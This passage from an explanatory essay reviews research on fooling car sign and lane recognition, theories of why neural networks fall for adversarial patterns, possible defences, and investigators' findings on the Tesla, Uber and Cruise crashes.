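The researchers put the false signs directly ahead or off to one side and drove past ten times in each scenario, while an observer in the back seat watched the displays. Between runs, they drove away and cleared the car's memory so that a sign stored in one run could not count in the next. One false sign made the first car display a 5 km/h speed limit, and the other made the second car display a children crossing sign. The false sign appeared on the display in 97% of runs.

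This fits the prediction that false signs should be easier, but it doesn't isolate the effect of memory, because DiffSign is also a stronger attack than the ones on the rooftop. Both cars only displayed the signs. The needless stops that the paper reports happened in simulation, where the car stopped for a DiffSign picture in all ten runs but never for the older patterns, which it detected too late. In outdoor tests of the same detector, the Zhao pattern worked from about 15 metres and DiffSign from 30. One detection may therefore be enough for a car to display a sign, but to brake for it, the car also needs to detect it from far enough away.

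To see if people would notice the altered signs, the team asked 121 participants whether each picture contained a real sign. Only 21% said yes for DiffSign, compared with 90% for genuine signs. Only 41% thought the pictures were likely to appear in daily life, so many of them would probably look strange to a passing driver. In a separate test, the team left the lettering out of the description of a stop sign. People then recognised a stop sign in 19% of the pictures, while the detector recognised one in 82%.

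The defences that Ma and colleagues tried did not help much. One, a program that looks for suspicious patches, cut DiffSign's success rate to 44%, but the detector then found only 4% of genuine signs. With another, the detector found 97% of genuine signs, but 83% of the attacks still succeeded.

An older experiment on altered speed limit signs had a lower success rate, even after the researchers had discarded most of their candidate signs. Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at Harman, a car electronics supplier, describe it in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019). They showed about 1,500 candidate signs on a television, photographed them from various angles, and kept roughly 100 that misled a second classifier in more than 90% of views. They picked a smaller set of these by hand, printed it, and drove an unnamed car around a test track in the Negev desert at 30 to 70 km/h.

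About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and did so on almost every lap. The count includes signs that froze the recognition system for about a minute, but not signs that it ignored. The printed signs were the best of a large batch, so a typical candidate would presumably have done much worse. The team recorded the system's output from the car's internal network and reported no effect on its driving.

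None of these tests made a production car classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the famous error of 2017. That error may be especially hard to cause. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) reports that it was the hardest change tried on research models, probably because the two signs look so different.

Wang and colleagues point out that a car's memory of the signs it has read would complicate such an attack further. If the car keeps its first reading, the stickers have to work from far away. If a later reading replaces the first, a false speed limit has to still fool the car at close range, and a car approaching an altered stop sign might show its driver the right sign and the wrong one in turn. Much of the research does not yet address these questions. For instance, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) report success rates of up to 90% in *The Outline of Deception*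 for stickers that follow the edge of a sign, but they tested sign recognition networks, not cars.

### Cars that acted on what they detected

In a handful of tests, all from 2021 or earlier, the car's behavior changed as well as its display. The security company McAfee described the best-known tests in February 2020. They used two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, with cameras from the supplier Mobileye. When the researchers put four specially designed stickers on a 35 mph sign, the camera read it as 85 mph. They then removed stickers and found that a two-inch strip of black tape lengthening the middle bar of the 3 was enough to cause the error.

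On these cars, a driver could double-tap a lever to switch on cruise control at the speed on the sign. The car set its cruise control to 85 mph and began to accelerate, and the tester braked well before it reached that speed. According to McAfee, this seemed possible only on the first version of the feature.

The tape makes a 3 look a little like an 8, so this mistake is easier to understand than reading a stop sign as a speed limit sign. A person might also misread the number at a glance, but probably wouldn't speed up to 85.

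A 2020 car with a newer Mobileye camera read the sign correctly in what McAfee called very limited testing. CBS News' *Tesla tricked into speeding by researchers using electrical tape* reports that Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's cameras in 2016. In Claims Journal's *Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Into Speeding in a Test* (2020), Mobileye replied that autonomous vehicles would use crowdsourced maps in addition to sensing. That plan is reasonable for future cars, but it did not help the 2016 models still on the road.

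Tests with lane markings gave a similar result a year earlier. In *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese technology company Tencent, first tried to make a Tesla lose track of a real lane line. The lab succeeded only with patches so conspicuous that a driver would surely notice them, and concluded that the lane detection was robust. It suspected that Tesla had trained the system on many broken and partly covered lines.

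Tencent Keen Security Lab then did the opposite, sticking a few small markers on the ground at an intersection. The car, steering itself, followed them as if they continued its lane and crossed into the lane for oncoming traffic. Here too, adding something false was easier than hiding something real, though the lab does not connect this with any memory for signs. A network that can find a worn line from a few traces of paint may also accept a few stickers as a line. In a later study, *Too Good to Be Safe*, Jing, Tang and colleagues (2021) also misled a real vehicle in its automatic steering mode.

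Tesla replied that the lane test was "not a real-world concern", because a driver can easily take over and should always be ready to. This argument is somewhat persuasive, but only for a car with an attentive driver.

An attacker can also project an image instead of putting stickers on a sign. *Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2020) tested "phantoms", flat pictures of objects shown briefly by a projector or screen. A Tesla Model X braked for a picture of a pedestrian projected onto the road. A Mobileye 630, a driver-assistance device, only issued false notifications about road signs.

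*Demo* (2021) describes a demonstration on a university campus in which a Model X on Autopilot approached a 42-inch television playing a McDonald's advertisement. The researchers had added a stop sign to nine frames, about half a second of video, and the car stopped in the middle of the road. On the project's web page, Nassi and colleagues report the same reaction to a sign that lasted only 125 milliseconds.

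A person who spotted the phantom stop sign would also call it a stop sign, so it is not an adversarial example in the usual sense. The car's mistake was to obey a stop sign inside a hamburger advertisement. Its depth sensors had detected no solid object there, and the researchers guess that Tesla had chosen, to be safe, to make the car brake whenever the camera detected something. They also built a filter from four small networks that check an object's light, surface, depth and surroundings. In their tests, it separated phantoms from real objects with very few errors. Better perception may therefore fix much of this problem without anything as broad as common sense.

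None of these experiments involved a robotaxi, and an attack that fools a consumer car's camera may not fool a car with lidar, detailed maps and a planner that can compensate for brief errors. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks made a detector miss its target more than 70% of the time but did not affect a complete driving system with tracking, planning and control.

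### Attacks outside the laboratory

None of these studies documents a malicious attack of this kind on a public road. McAfee called its work "highly academic" at the time. Tesla told the Tencent team in 2019 that it had "never seen a single customer ever affected" by any of the research in their report.

This is weak evidence that nobody has tried. Tesla's statement covers one manufacturer and one set of attacks, and it is more than seven years old. A successful attack might also be hard to recognise afterwards. Investigators could mistake stickers for vandalism and a missed stop sign for driver error, and a projected sign leaves no trace at the roadside.

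## Why do networks react to patterns that people ignore?

The stickers on the 2017 stop sign changed its label because each of them pushed the network's score in the same direction, but that doesn't explain why training gave those patches of the image so much influence. Researchers have offered several explanations, and Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, wrote that the field had reached no consensus. Which explanation is right affects whether these failures show a lack of common sense, because in some the network makes a senseless mistake, and in others it uses real information that people don't use.

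### Any cue that predicts the label

Training adjusts a network until its labels are right, regardless of which cues it uses. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in training but isn't what the task is about. In their survey *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than guessing once the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned to use the corners. Rules based on corners, shape or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) would all have given the right answers in training, so the training pictures could not have ruled out the corner rule.

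Real data contains similar coincidences. Cows in photographs usually stand on grass, and networks have failed to recognise cows on beaches. One network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible in the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because rates differed between hospitals. Networks that learn to drive in simulators also pick up shortcuts (see a later section). Animals do too. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to distinguish colours in a maze but were smelling the paint.

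Surface texture is an especially useful cue for recognising objects. For *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 pictures in which shape and texture disagreed, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People and networks then classified each picture as one of 16 kinds of object. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used network, chose the shape 22.1% of the time, and three other networks did so 17% to 43% of the time.

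This preference came largely from the training pictures. The networks had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The team repainted these photographs in the styles of random paintings so that texture no longer identified the object. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures chose the shape 81% of the time. It also handled most kinds of noise and distortion better, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76% to 60%. When the team trained on both sets, ending with the ordinary photographs, that accuracy rose to about 77%.

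Reliance on local surface detail may partly explain what happened in 2017, since a network that relies on it should be easy to mislead with rectangles that leave a sign's outline intact. But the experiment didn't include road signs, and its networks are now old. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) note in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* that larger networks and training sets have narrowed the gap between machines and people. Machines surpass people under some kinds of image noise, though the two still make different mistakes.

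### A training set in which almost every label looks wrong

People can see texture, but many adversarial examples involve changes too faint for a person to notice. Most earlier researchers had treated these as glitches. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the faint patterns are real features of the photographs that predict the label, but that a small perturbation can reverse them.

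The definition is simplest with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any number f(x) calculated from an image x, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. It is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, meaning that f(x) tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if that average stays above zero after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image.

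Suppose that each feature of a sign's image has a score, which is positive if the feature points to the right label and negative if it points to the wrong one. The sign's outline averages 0.9 and a faint grain in the image averages 0.5. If an attacker can lower the outline's score by 0.2 and the grain's by 0.8, the outline still points to the right label, at 0.7, but the grain now points to the wrong one, at −0.3. Ordinary training teaches the network to use both features, because both improve accuracy.

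To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They first trained an ordinary network. Then they picked a new label for each training photograph and adjusted the pixels very slightly until the network gave that label. For instance, the network might classify a photograph as "deer" when it still looked exactly like a cat to a person, and the team would label it "deer". In the resulting set, almost every label looked wrong. Finally, they trained a new network on this set alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

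When the team picked the false labels at random, the new network labelled 63.3% of the ordinary photographs correctly, even though its training set was full of cats labelled as deer. Guessing would get 10%, and a normally trained network got 95.3%. The faint "deer" pattern must therefore also occur in ordinary photographs of deer, or learning it would not have helped.

A possible flaw is that the perturbations may also have slightly strengthened some visible deer-like features. To address this, the team ran a second version of the experiment with a fixed scheme in which every cat, say, became a deer. A network that relied on visible shape could then do well in training, but it would get ordinary photographs wrong because it would label every cat "deer". The new network still got 43.7% of them right. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated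 both versions and got 62.0% and 33.4% respectively.

This is good evidence that at least some of the patterns carry real information. It also helps explain why a perturbation designed using one network sometimes works on another, since two networks trained on similar photographs will learn similar faint features. The researchers who attacked production cars with patterns designed using public detectors relied on this transfer, but they mostly failed when they tried to hide a sign. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, the network has done what it was trained to do, which was to get the labels right using any available cue.

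### Patterns that teach nothing

Some adversarial examples don't fit this account. Crawford and colleagues call a perturbation a "bug" if it exploits a quirk of one particular network. Following an earlier experiment by Preetum Nakkiran, they searched for changes that misled one network but not a group of others that differed only in their random starting weights. They then trained new networks on these images under their false labels, which were chosen either at random or by a fixed scheme. The new networks' accuracy on ordinary photographs was 11.3% with random labels and 7.8% with the fixed scheme, about the same as guessing.

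Bugs were common among the weakest attacks but almost absent among stronger ones. They also disappeared easily. After small random crops, rotations and colour changes, 86% of the altered images returned to their original label, whereas ordinary adversarial examples kept the false label 95% of the time. The 2017 stickers had to keep working while a camera moved, so they probably exploited shared features more than bugs. However, Crawford and colleagues tested only small digital images.

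Another explanation is that networks store more features than they have neurons. The toy model that Gorton and Lewis used had to fit 100 features into 20 neurons. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of the neurons' activity, and 20 neurons have room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another, so some directions overlap. In this arrangement, called superposition, turning up one feature also turns up others a little. This does little harm in ordinary images, where few features are active at once, but an attacker can turn up dozens of unrelated features together so that their small overlaps with the "speed limit" feature add up.

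In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) calculated which perturbation should work best on small artificial networks if such interference made them vulnerable. Standard attacks produced nearly the same perturbation, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. The researchers conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but isn't the only possible cause.

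Gorton and Lewis found that training toy networks to resist attacks reduced the overlap, and they saw indirect signs of the same effect in a real image classifier. They also reinterpret the mislabelled training set, arguing that a network can learn from it because the perturbations combine pieces of useful features. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, had made the related argument that patterns which look meaningless on their own can be entangled with features people would recognise. These explanations are largely compatible, and none of them involves everyday knowledge.

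### People respond to the patterns a little

If the patterns carry real information, people might pick up some of it too. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) added a layer to each of ten networks that blurred images roughly as the eye does, then designed perturbations to mislead all ten at once. They showed 38 people each photograph for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a flickering mask, and asked them to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". People made more mistakes when a photograph had the perturbation than when it had none or had the same perturbation upside down, so the noise alone can't explain the effect.

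In another condition, neither of the labels people could choose was right. For example, the photograph might show an aeroplane, with a perturbation that made networks more likely to label it "dog". People chose the targeted label more than half the time. But with unlimited time, the perturbations generally did not change what people said they saw.

Veerabadran and colleagues later removed the time limit. They showed people two nearly identical versions of a photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. Each pixel differed from the original by at most 16 of the 255 brightness steps, and in some trials by at most 2. People chose the version that networks rated as more cat-like about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. The effect is real but small, and a driver doesn't have to choose between two nearly identical signs. The octagon and the word on it would normally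 outweigh such a small effect.

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked people to guess how networks had labelled various images. Most were abstract patterns that the networks had labelled as familiar objects, such as a golden blob labelled "bagel". When the choice was between the machine's label and one random alternative, people picked the machine's label 74% of the time. When there were 48 labels to choose from, about nine in ten people agreed with the machine more often than chance.

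Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) pointed out in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that a person could beat chance in the 48-label test by matching the machine on two of the 48 images. Agreement averaged about 10%, compared with 2% for guessing, and none of the 335 participants matched the machine on half the images. They then ran a test in which the wrong options also looked plausible. For an orange curve that the network labelled a volcano, the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Agreement in this test was 28.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. People could apparently tell what sort of thing the network had detected, but not which label it had assigned.

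### Better sight or better judgement?

A driver would almost certainly stop at the altered stop sign from 2017. One explanation is that people see better, giving the octagon and the lettering more weight than a few rectangles. The other, and the only one that involves common sense, is that people also know that a 45 mph sign isn't a red octagon and doesn't belong at the entrance to a junction, so they would reject that reading even if it occurred to them.

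The original experiment can't distinguish between them, because its networks received a small crop of the sign with no junction in it. A person shown the same crop would presumably still answer "stop", which suggests sight alone is enough in this case. People do notice such alterations. *Human Drivers' Situation Awareness of Autonomous Driving Under Physical-world Attacks* (Zhang, Chen and Xiong, 2023) surveyed 100 American car owners and found that they were less sure of an altered stop sign than of a clean one. But they didn't seem to realise that the change could fool a car, and on average they leaned towards thinking its AI would cope.

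If the trouble is mainly poor sight, better training should fix it without adding any everyday knowledge. The most widely used defence, according to *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), is adversarial training. At each step, software attacks the current network and then trains it to give the altered images their correct labels. Ordinary training minimises the average error J(f(x), y). Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst case:

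average over images of max J( f(x + δ), y ), for every δ up to a fixed size

The CIFAR-10 accuracies in the table come from Crawford and colleagues, and the ImageNet accuracies come from Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. The two teams used different attacks, so the CIFAR-10 rows can't be compared directly with the ImageNet rows.

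| Network | Largest change to a pixel | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8/255 | 94.1% | 0.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 8/255 | 87.8% | 61.6% |
| The same network, stronger attack | 16/255 | 87.8% | 14.2% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-101, adversarial training | 4/255 | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ImageNet, Swin-L, adversarial training | 4/255 | 79.7% | 62.3% |

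Adversarial training works, but on CIFAR-10 it lowered ordinary accuracy by about six points, and most of the protection disappeared when the attack doubled in strength. Even Swin-L, the best of the four ImageNet networks that Reznik and colleagues chose for their high resistance to attack, misclassified more than a third of the attacked images. These attacks were much fainter than a sticker. A change of 4/255 is 1.6% of the brightness range, while a black sticker on white lettering can change a pixel by most of the range. To protect a network against stickers, a developer would have to train it on images that contain them.

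Resistance to attack also does not make a network classify images as people do. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to find 1,008 images on which two attack-resistant networks disagreed. For example, one might favour "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels. The other participants' majority choice predicted a person's choice 85% to 87% of the time, while each of the four networks predicted it 49% to 51% of the time.

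The networks' figure overstates how much they differ from people. On every image, exactly one of the two networks had to match the person, so the four were bound to average 50%. Seventeen other attack-resistant networks, which were not used to make the images, provide a fairer comparison. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. That gap is still sizeable, and the task required no knowledge of roads or junctions.

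### Guarantees against patches

Adversarial training offers no guarantee, since an attack better than those used in training may still succeed. Certified defences give a mathematical guarantee, within stated limits. In randomised smoothing, for example, the network labels many copies of an image, each with different random noise added, and the software chooses the most common label. If that label wins by enough, no perturbation below a certain total size can change the result. A sticker usually changes the image too much for this guarantee to apply, but other voting methods can protect against it because it covers only part of the image.

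Suppose that a classifier uses 32 overlapping vertical strips of a 32-by-32 image, each four pixels wide, with one starting at every column and wrapping round at the edge. It labels each strip separately and gives the image the most common label. A sticker five pixels wide touches at most eight strips. If 25 strips are labelled "stop" and 5 "speed limit", the sticker can change at most eight labels, so "stop" still wins by at least 17 to 13, whatever the attacker prints on it. Two such stickers can touch 16 strips, enough to make "speed limit" win by 21 to 9. The guarantee therefore depends on the number and size of the stickers. It could never cover the 2017 poster, which replaced the whole face of the sign.

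The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each vote uses only a small part of the image. The 2018 texture study by Geirhos and colleagues gives a rough idea of the loss, though it didn't test a defence. It includes networks that combine evidence from small squares without processing the image as a whole. The right label was among the network's top five for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs with squares 9 pixels wide and 86.4% with squares 33 pixels wide, compared with 92.9% for a standard network. Larger squares improve accuracy, but a sticker then overlaps more of them. A network built this way also can't use the outline of a large object, which is the cue people rely on most.

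### Ordinary stickers

Most people who put stickers on road signs aren't trying to fool a neural network. In *Traffic Sign Classifiers Under Physical World Realistic Sticker Occlusions*, Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues (2022) tested how such stickers affect 11 classifiers trained on German signs. They added ordinary stickers to photographs of signs and matched the brightness, contrast and blur. Up to five stickers in random positions, covering as much as a fifth of the sign, barely affected accuracy.

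To find the most harmful positions, the team's software then tried each sticker in 100 random places, kept the sticker and place that raised the error most, and moved on to the next sticker. For the field test, the team put real stickers in those positions and drove towards the signs from 50 metres away, with a phone on the dashboard. They tested two or three of the classifiers on each sign, and also tried stickers made with the 2017 method.

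| Sign | Clean | 2017 method | Ordinary stickers in the worst positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 97.9% | 29.2% | 0.7% |
| Yield | 100% | 67.1% | 2.6% |
| No entry | 99.6% | 72.0% | 5.2% |
| Children crossing | 100% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Stop | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The ordinary stickers caused more errors than the computer-designed ones, and Bayzidi and colleagues think this is because the ordinary stickers covered the features that set each sign apart. Only the digit 3 distinguishes a 30 km/h sign from a 20 or an 80. Bayzidi and colleagues suspect that the 2017 method also worked mainly by covering parts of the sign. The stop sign has a word and a shape that no other sign in the German collection shares, and neither method ever changed how it was classified.

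A person would also have trouble reading a speed limit sign whose first digit was covered by a sticker, so this mistake is less strange than the one in 2017. But a sensible driver would realise that the digit was missing and wouldn't settle on another number. Bayzidi and colleagues suggest a similar check, in which software accepts "30 km/h" only if it can find a 3 on the sign, but they don't report testing it.

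### Checking a label against its surroundings

A similar check could compare a sign with its location, as El-Gaaly suggested in 2017. The simplest version multiplies two sets of odds:

odds after the check = odds from the classifier × odds from the location

Suppose that 45 mph signs are one-fiftieth as common as stop signs at the entrance to a junction. The first 2017 network's misreadings had an average confidence of about 62%. If "stop" had received 30%, the odds of a speed limit sign rather than a stop sign would be 62/30 × 1/50, or about 0.04. That makes "stop" 96% likely, so the check would have corrected the error. The second network was sometimes 99% confident in its wrong label. If "stop" had received the other 1%, the odds would be 99 × 1/50, still about two to one in favour of the speed limit sign.

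A stricter rule would correct that error too. If the location made a speed limit sign a thousand times less likely than a stop sign, the odds of a speed limit sign would fall to about 0.1, and "stop" would be 91% likely. But a rule that strict could also make the car miss a real stop sign. If a road worker held up a stop sign halfway along a street, a similar rule might treat a stop sign there as a thousand times less likely than the alternatives. Even if the classifier was 99% confident in "stop", the check would reduce that to about 9%, and the car might drive on.

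A location check also can't catch a wrong label that is plausible for the location. Autoblog reported that in one of the 2017 tests, grey stickers over the arrow on a right-turn sign made the network label it a stop sign two-thirds of the time. A stop sign would be plausible in many places where drivers turn right. A separate check of the sign's outline might catch this error, unless the attacker had found a way to defeat that check too.

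A table of how likely stop signs are in different places could help a car judge whether a sign belongs where it appears, but a car relying on that table would also ignore a road worker with a stop sign in an unusual place. A person would see the cones and high-visibility vest, understand why the sign was there, and stop.

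## What did investigators find after the early self-driving crashes?

Four early crashes in the United States show how cars can fail even when nobody has tampered with anything. In 2016 and 2019, two Teslas drove under trailers crossing the road. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman wheeling a bicycle across a street, and in 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman whom another car had just hit. The Uber and Cruise cars recorded what their software was computing. Investigators could therefore distinguish between poor perception, missing knowledge, knowledge the software had but didn't apply, and poor fallback behavior far better than anyone can from a bystander's video.

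### Trailers across the road in Florida

On 7 May 2016, Joshua Brown was travelling in a Tesla Model S on a divided highway near Williston, Florida. He had switched on Autopilot, which keeps the car in its lane and at a set speed, and slows it behind slower traffic. A lorry coming the other way turned left across his path. Neither Brown nor the car braked, and the car went under the trailer, killing him.

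The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) examined why the emergency braking had not activated. According to NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), the car would brake only if its radar and camera both detected an obstacle. The camera's software identified vehicles using a large collection of pictures of their backs, and engineers had designed the radar to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car. A trailer seen from the side and moving across the road met neither condition. Engineers had kept the conditions narrow to prevent false alarms, since braking hard for no reason on a fast road is also dangerous.

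Tesla was not unusual in this. NHTSA asked a dozen carmakers about the emergency braking in their cars up to the 2016 model year, and none had designed it to handle crossing traffic. On a test track, a Mercedes did no better than the Tesla against a crossing target. NHTSA found no defect and closed the investigation in January 2017.

A person could have known to brake without recognising the trailer, because anything that blocks the whole lane is a reason to brake. NHTSA calculated that the lorry should have been visible for at least seven seconds. The car therefore had poor perception and also lacked this basic knowledge about obstacles.

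Autopilot relied on the driver as a fallback, but he also failed to prevent the crash. New Equipment Digest reported that Brown had his hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of the 37 minutes he spent on Autopilot. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents, attributed the crash to the lorry driver's failure to give way, combined with Brown's inattention and overreliance on the automation. It also found that Autopilot's design allowed this overreliance.

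On 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot hit a trailer that was crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida. The roof came off, as in 2016, and the driver died. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* reports that the car kept to its set speed of 69 mph until the impact because no vehicle was ahead of it in its lane. The collision warning and emergency braking never came on.

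Tesla had updated Autopilot after the Williston crash, partly to keep drivers attentive. From September 2016, drivers who ignored several warnings to hold the wheel lost the use of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. This could hardly have helped in Delray Beach, because there was too little time for several warnings. The driver had switched on automatic steering only 9.9 seconds before the crash, and the car had detected no hands on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds.

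A similar crash could happen again partly because drivers could still use Autopilot on roads with crossing traffic. Tesla told NHTSA that it had designed the automatic steering for highways with a central divider and clear lane markings, but the software allowed its use on any type of road. Both highways had a median, so they arguably fitted that description. But the NTSB counted 34 side roads and driveways along five miles of the Delray Beach road, and about 100 large vehicles a day used the farm entrance where the lorry came out.

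Better braking was not an easy remedy in 2016, because earlier government-sponsored tests had found that such systems usually recognised crossing vehicles very late or not at all. A much simpler measure was to use map data to disable automated steering on roads with crossing traffic, which would have left both men to do their own driving. They might still not have braked, but they would no longer have had a reason not to watch the road. Transport Topics' *NTSB* reported that, after the second crash, Tesla maintained that attentive drivers are safer with Autopilot than without it. Even if that is true, it doesn't address the danger to drivers who have stopped paying attention.

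### The Uber test car in Tempe

Uber's car was supposed to do all the driving, so its designers had to make it handle crossing traffic. On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, 380 feet from the nearest marked crossing. The streetlights were working. The car, a Volvo with Uber's own sensors and software, was approaching at about 45 mph with a safety driver in the front seat.

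The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the car hit her. The NTSB obtained the label the software gave her at each moment and the path it predicted for her.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between standing still and along the left lane |
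| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains why the predictions were so poor. The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its label. For example, the software normally gave a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. But whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions and treated the object as new. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software predicted that it would stay where it was.

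Herzberg's actual movement was easy to extrapolate. She was about 10 feet from the median when the car first detected her. Going by the lane widths in the NTSB report, she was about 20 feet from it 1.7 seconds later, when she had just entered the left lane. At that pace, roughly 6 feet per second, she would be about 43 feet from the median at impact, which is inside the car's lane. Extending a straight line through those two positions would have predicted the collision almost four seconds ahead. The car was then 243 feet away and could have stopped in 2.1 seconds with full braking.

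The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crossing. It could still predict that someone would cross if it kept labelling them a pedestrian long enough to measure their movement, but it never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian.

People at Uber knew that pedestrians cross in the middle of the road, but the company had not built that knowledge into its software. Safety drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians, and Uber's training course used motorised dummies to prepare drivers for them. The median also had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, although signs beside it prohibited crossing.

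By 1.5 seconds before impact, Herzberg was partly in the car's lane. The software treated her as a stationary object and planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards. Three-tenths of a second later, that plan no longer worked and the software registered an emergency.

The car still didn't brake hard. Uber had added a one-second delay, called action suppression, to keep false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and the safety driver could take over. The car would then brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision within its permitted limits. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gently. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

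Removing the delay alone would probably have made little difference. Uber limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and let it increase by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. At that rate, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum, and only 1.2 seconds remained. A rough calculation that ignores the brakes' own response time suggests that, without the delay, the car would have hit at about 35 mph, or about 23 mph with the faster build-up Uber adopted after the crash. The system had already lost far more time during the four seconds it spent changing labels.

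The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might have saved Herzberg. Uber had switched it off during automated driving because the Volvo system's radar could interfere with Uber's and because the brakes had no way to prioritise between commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk with its braking system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got broadly similar results with a real Volvo and a dummy pushing a bicycle.

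The safety driver was there to step in when the system failed like this, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

But it also held Uber responsible for what it called an inadequate safety culture. The company had no dedicated safety manager and rarely reviewed the videos from its driver-facing cameras. About five months before the crash, it had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. Research on automation has long found that people are bad at watching for rare failures, and that they get worse as the machine gets more reliable.

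All four causes contributed to this crash. The software never recognised the woman as a pedestrian, which is poor perception, and did not account for people crossing there, which is missing knowledge. It had her earlier positions but did not use them, which is at least close to unapplied knowledge. The fallback relied on a person who wasn't looking.

A driver unsure whether the shape ahead was a car or a bicycle would still have known that it was the same object as a moment ago and that it was moving across the road. DARPA's concept paper counts this kind of understanding of physical objects as part of common sense. Uber added what its software needed here with ordinary programming. After the crash, its engineers changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changed and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. When they ran the recorded sensor data through the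 new version, it identified Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking with more than four seconds left. Uber ran this simulation itself, and the new version contained other improvements, but the result is plausible given how early the sensors had detected her.

### Cruise's pull-over in San Francisco

By 2023, Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors, was carrying passengers in San Francisco in driverless cars. On the night of 2 October, a woman walked into a crosswalk against the signal and paused in the lane to the left of a Cruise car. A Nissan with a human driver hit her at about 22 mph without braking, carried her forward, and threw her in front of the Cruise car.

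Cruise (2024) filed two investigations of these events with a California regulator. In one, a technical analysis with parts blacked out, the engineering firm Exponent concluded that a human driver probably couldn't have avoided hitting the woman. The Nissan struck her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. A driver surprised at night typically takes two to three seconds to respond, and stopping from that speed takes at least another 1.1 seconds, so even a quick driver would have been slightly too late.

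It's less clear whether a computer could have avoided hitting her. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her completely if it had begun braking 0.78 seconds before impact, when she landed in its lane. Software that slowed the car as soon as the Nissan hit her would have had about two seconds available. Yet Exponent's summary says that the collision might have been unavoidable even then, and the public version of its report leaves out too much of the calculation to explain the difference.

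The car had tracked both the woman and the Nissan correctly, and its predicted paths for them were consistent with a collision. But its planning did not consider what such a collision might do, such as throw her into the next lane. The car sped up from 17.6 to 19.1 mph after the Nissan hit her, and it started to brake only a quarter of a second before it hit her too.

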